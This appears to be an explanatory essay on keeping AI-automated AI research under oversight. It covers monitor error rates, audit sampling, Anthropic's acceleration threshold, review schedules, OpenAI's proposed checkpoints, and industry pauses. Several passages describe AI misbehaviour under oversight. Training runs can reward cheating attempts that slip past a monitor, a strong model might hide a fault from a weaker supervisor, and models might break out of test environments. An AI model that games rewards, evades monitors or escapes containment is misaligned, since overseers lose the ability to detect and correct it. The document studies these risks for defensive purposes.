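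Automated monitors can quickly produce many false alarms. The monitor in the experiment by Das and colleagues caught about 71 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of safe ones. If those rates held for 100,000 outputs, of which 100 were harmful, it would catch about 71 harmful outputs and raise about 9,700 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and checking them all at half an hour each would take about 4,900 hours. If people reviewed only the outputs also flagged by a second monitor with the same rates and unrelated errors, false alarms would fall to about 950, but people would see only about 50 of the 100 harmful outputs.

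Human audits of random samples help reveal what the AI reviewers miss. Suppose one change in a hundred still contains a fault after automated review. If people read 300 changes chosen at random, the probability that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The sample can stay at 300 whether the company makes ten thousand changes a month or a million, so this part of the outer loop does not have to grow with the inner one. Sampling works poorly for rare faults. If one change in 10,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including one, and people would have to read about 30,000 changes to reach 95 percent. In both cases, they also have to recognize the fault.

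Developers can also plant known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. Faults that are too easy to find make a reviewer look better than it is, so bugs from real incidents, like those in Anthropic's test, are more useful. Real incidents don't include faults that have never occurred, but developers can ask a separate team to invent some.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what developers do after an alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, also quoted by Mowshowitz, asks what happens if a training run continues without the attempt that the monitor stopped. Suppose 100 attempts cheat and the monitor catches 90. If developers discard those 90, the other 10 are still rewarded, and training reinforces whatever got them past the monitor, so the monitor's p falls with use. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this and still had details to work out. One precaution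 is to use the monitor only as an alarm, so that people investigate and fix the training task instead of filtering its results.

### How well weaker supervisors do

In Anthropic's 800-hour project on weak supervision, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak model's score and the score a strong model would reach after training on correct answers, while human researchers closed 23 percent. If the weak model scores 60 percent on a test and the strong model would reach 90 percent after that training, the strong model would score about 89 percent with the agents' result and 67 percent with the researchers'. Under good conditions, then, a strong model can learn almost everything it needs from a weaker supervisor.

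The conditions were favorable, however, because the researchers could score each method against correct answers, which supervisors of new research often don't have. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to production models. The experiment measured how much a strong model learns from a weak one, not whether the weak one would notice a fault that the strong one was hiding. Because AI agents designed the method, a company that adopted it would be relying on AI agents' own research to keep AI research in check.

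Anthropic also checked for bias in the AI judge that compared researchers' next steps with those of Claude models, by repeating the comparison on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time, so it wasn't just favouring other Claude models. If the researcher's choice was better in all 127 cases, the judge was wrong in about a fifth of them, but some of the models' suggestions may have been better. The judge also had information about how each session turned out, which a reviewer who has to approve an experiment before it runs would not have.

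No single kind of test covers all of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to expose bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Better checks don't limit the speed of the inner loop. Anthropic's policy addresses that speed with a threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, at issue in the August report, is observed or expected progress at twice the earlier rate, where the increase is plausibly due in large part to automation and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

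Double the rate means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, a company that used to triple both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year increased its effective compute ninefold. At double the rate, the increase is 81-fold, because two years of ninefold growth multiply. Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. A July version of the policy adds that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

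On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the one to investors was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

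Relying on expectations avoids some delay, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. In its first filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic had METR redact forecasts for future models. People also disagree about the observed record. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by July 15.

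Anthropic's policy calls for much more observation at the threshold. The company will keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will examine Claude's behaviour systematically, in part by studying the model's internal workings, and carry out ambitious security research. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Its risk reports will cover this work, and at least one independent expert will review them.

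None of these measures stops training, and log searches happen after the fact. The policy also recommends that the whole industry meet stricter standards, such as making a strong argument that AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting them unilaterally. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but METR's latest review of automated research took nearly three months. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

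### Reviews that follow progress

Anthropic publishes its regular risk reports every three to six months, however fast its models improve. Its earlier policy, from October 2024, instead called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training. The table compares the two approaches, using the company's example of ninefold yearly growth as the baseline.

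| Pace relative to baseline | Growth in a year | Growth between six-monthly reviews | Days until a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 3-fold | 230 |
| 1.3 | 17-fold | 4.2-fold | 177 |
| 2 | 81-fold | 9-fold | 115 |
| 3 | 729-fold | 27-fold | 77 |

If reviews happen every six months, each one has to cover more progress as the pace rises. A fourfold rule keeps the amount of progress per review constant, but it takes more of reviewers' time because reviews come due more often. At three times the baseline pace, a review like METR's latest would still be going on when the next one was due. Anthropic had a similar problem at a much slower pace. It lengthened its assessment interval from three months of improvements to six because teams were running frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones.

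If training stops during each review, however, the fourfold rule slows the learner automatically. Suppose each review takes 60 days. At the baseline pace, a fourfold increase and its review together take 290 days. A learner twice as fast needs 175 days, so it progresses only 1.7 times as fast overall. At three times the baseline pace, the company would spend 44 percent of its time waiting for reviews.

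OpenAI has proposed reviews of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run of a leading model. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing a series of capability thresholds and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

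To measure progress, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens a probability of pᵢ, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers can calculate it at any point in training, without waiting for new benchmarks. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a checkpoint based on perplexity alone could miss the progress that most worries reviewers. OpenAI has also not specified where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

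### Pausing alone and pausing together

OpenAI voluntarily paused some training in the summer of 2026. Altman said the company had stopped training its Astra model for two weeks and was still holding off on a larger run for a future model while it put new safeguards in place. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test those safeguards. Mowshowitz considers this a real slowdown, but he also quotes Joshua Saxe, who attributes it to self-interest because nobody wants to train models that break out of their test environments and create legal liability. GPT-6 Astra still came out in early September. The episode shows that a company can pause for weeks when it has its own reasons to, but it is weaker evidence that a company would accept a long pause that mainly benefits others.

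A company that pauses for too long risks falling behind. If it is three months ahead and its rivals keep their pace, they will catch up after a three-month pause. Anthropic argues in its policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the field. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating even though both would gain from cooperation.

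In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, defends the change and points out that the old policy had always allowed revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. But many people had understood the pledge as binding, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, raises the question of whether the company had benefited from that impression.

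Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers the case where rivals are close and at least one lacks good safeguards, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not commit to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive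 self-improvement.

The competitive argument is weaker against a joint pause. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work, and other developers would pause related work once notified. They would resume only after the capabilities had been analysed and adequate precautions were in place. This would amount to blocking review for the whole industry, triggered by test results rather than dates.

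Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, and they would have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause under such a system, as long as the others verifiably did the same. It thinks one company could pause immediately, but that this would be much less useful because it would mainly change who is in the lead.

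Verification is the hardest part of a deliberate pause. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes. A developer that kept training in secret during a pause could take the lead. Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a dangerous technology, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build. Developers could start with checks they can already make on themselves, such as logs of training runs and computing power used, and let outsiders inspect those before any pause begins.
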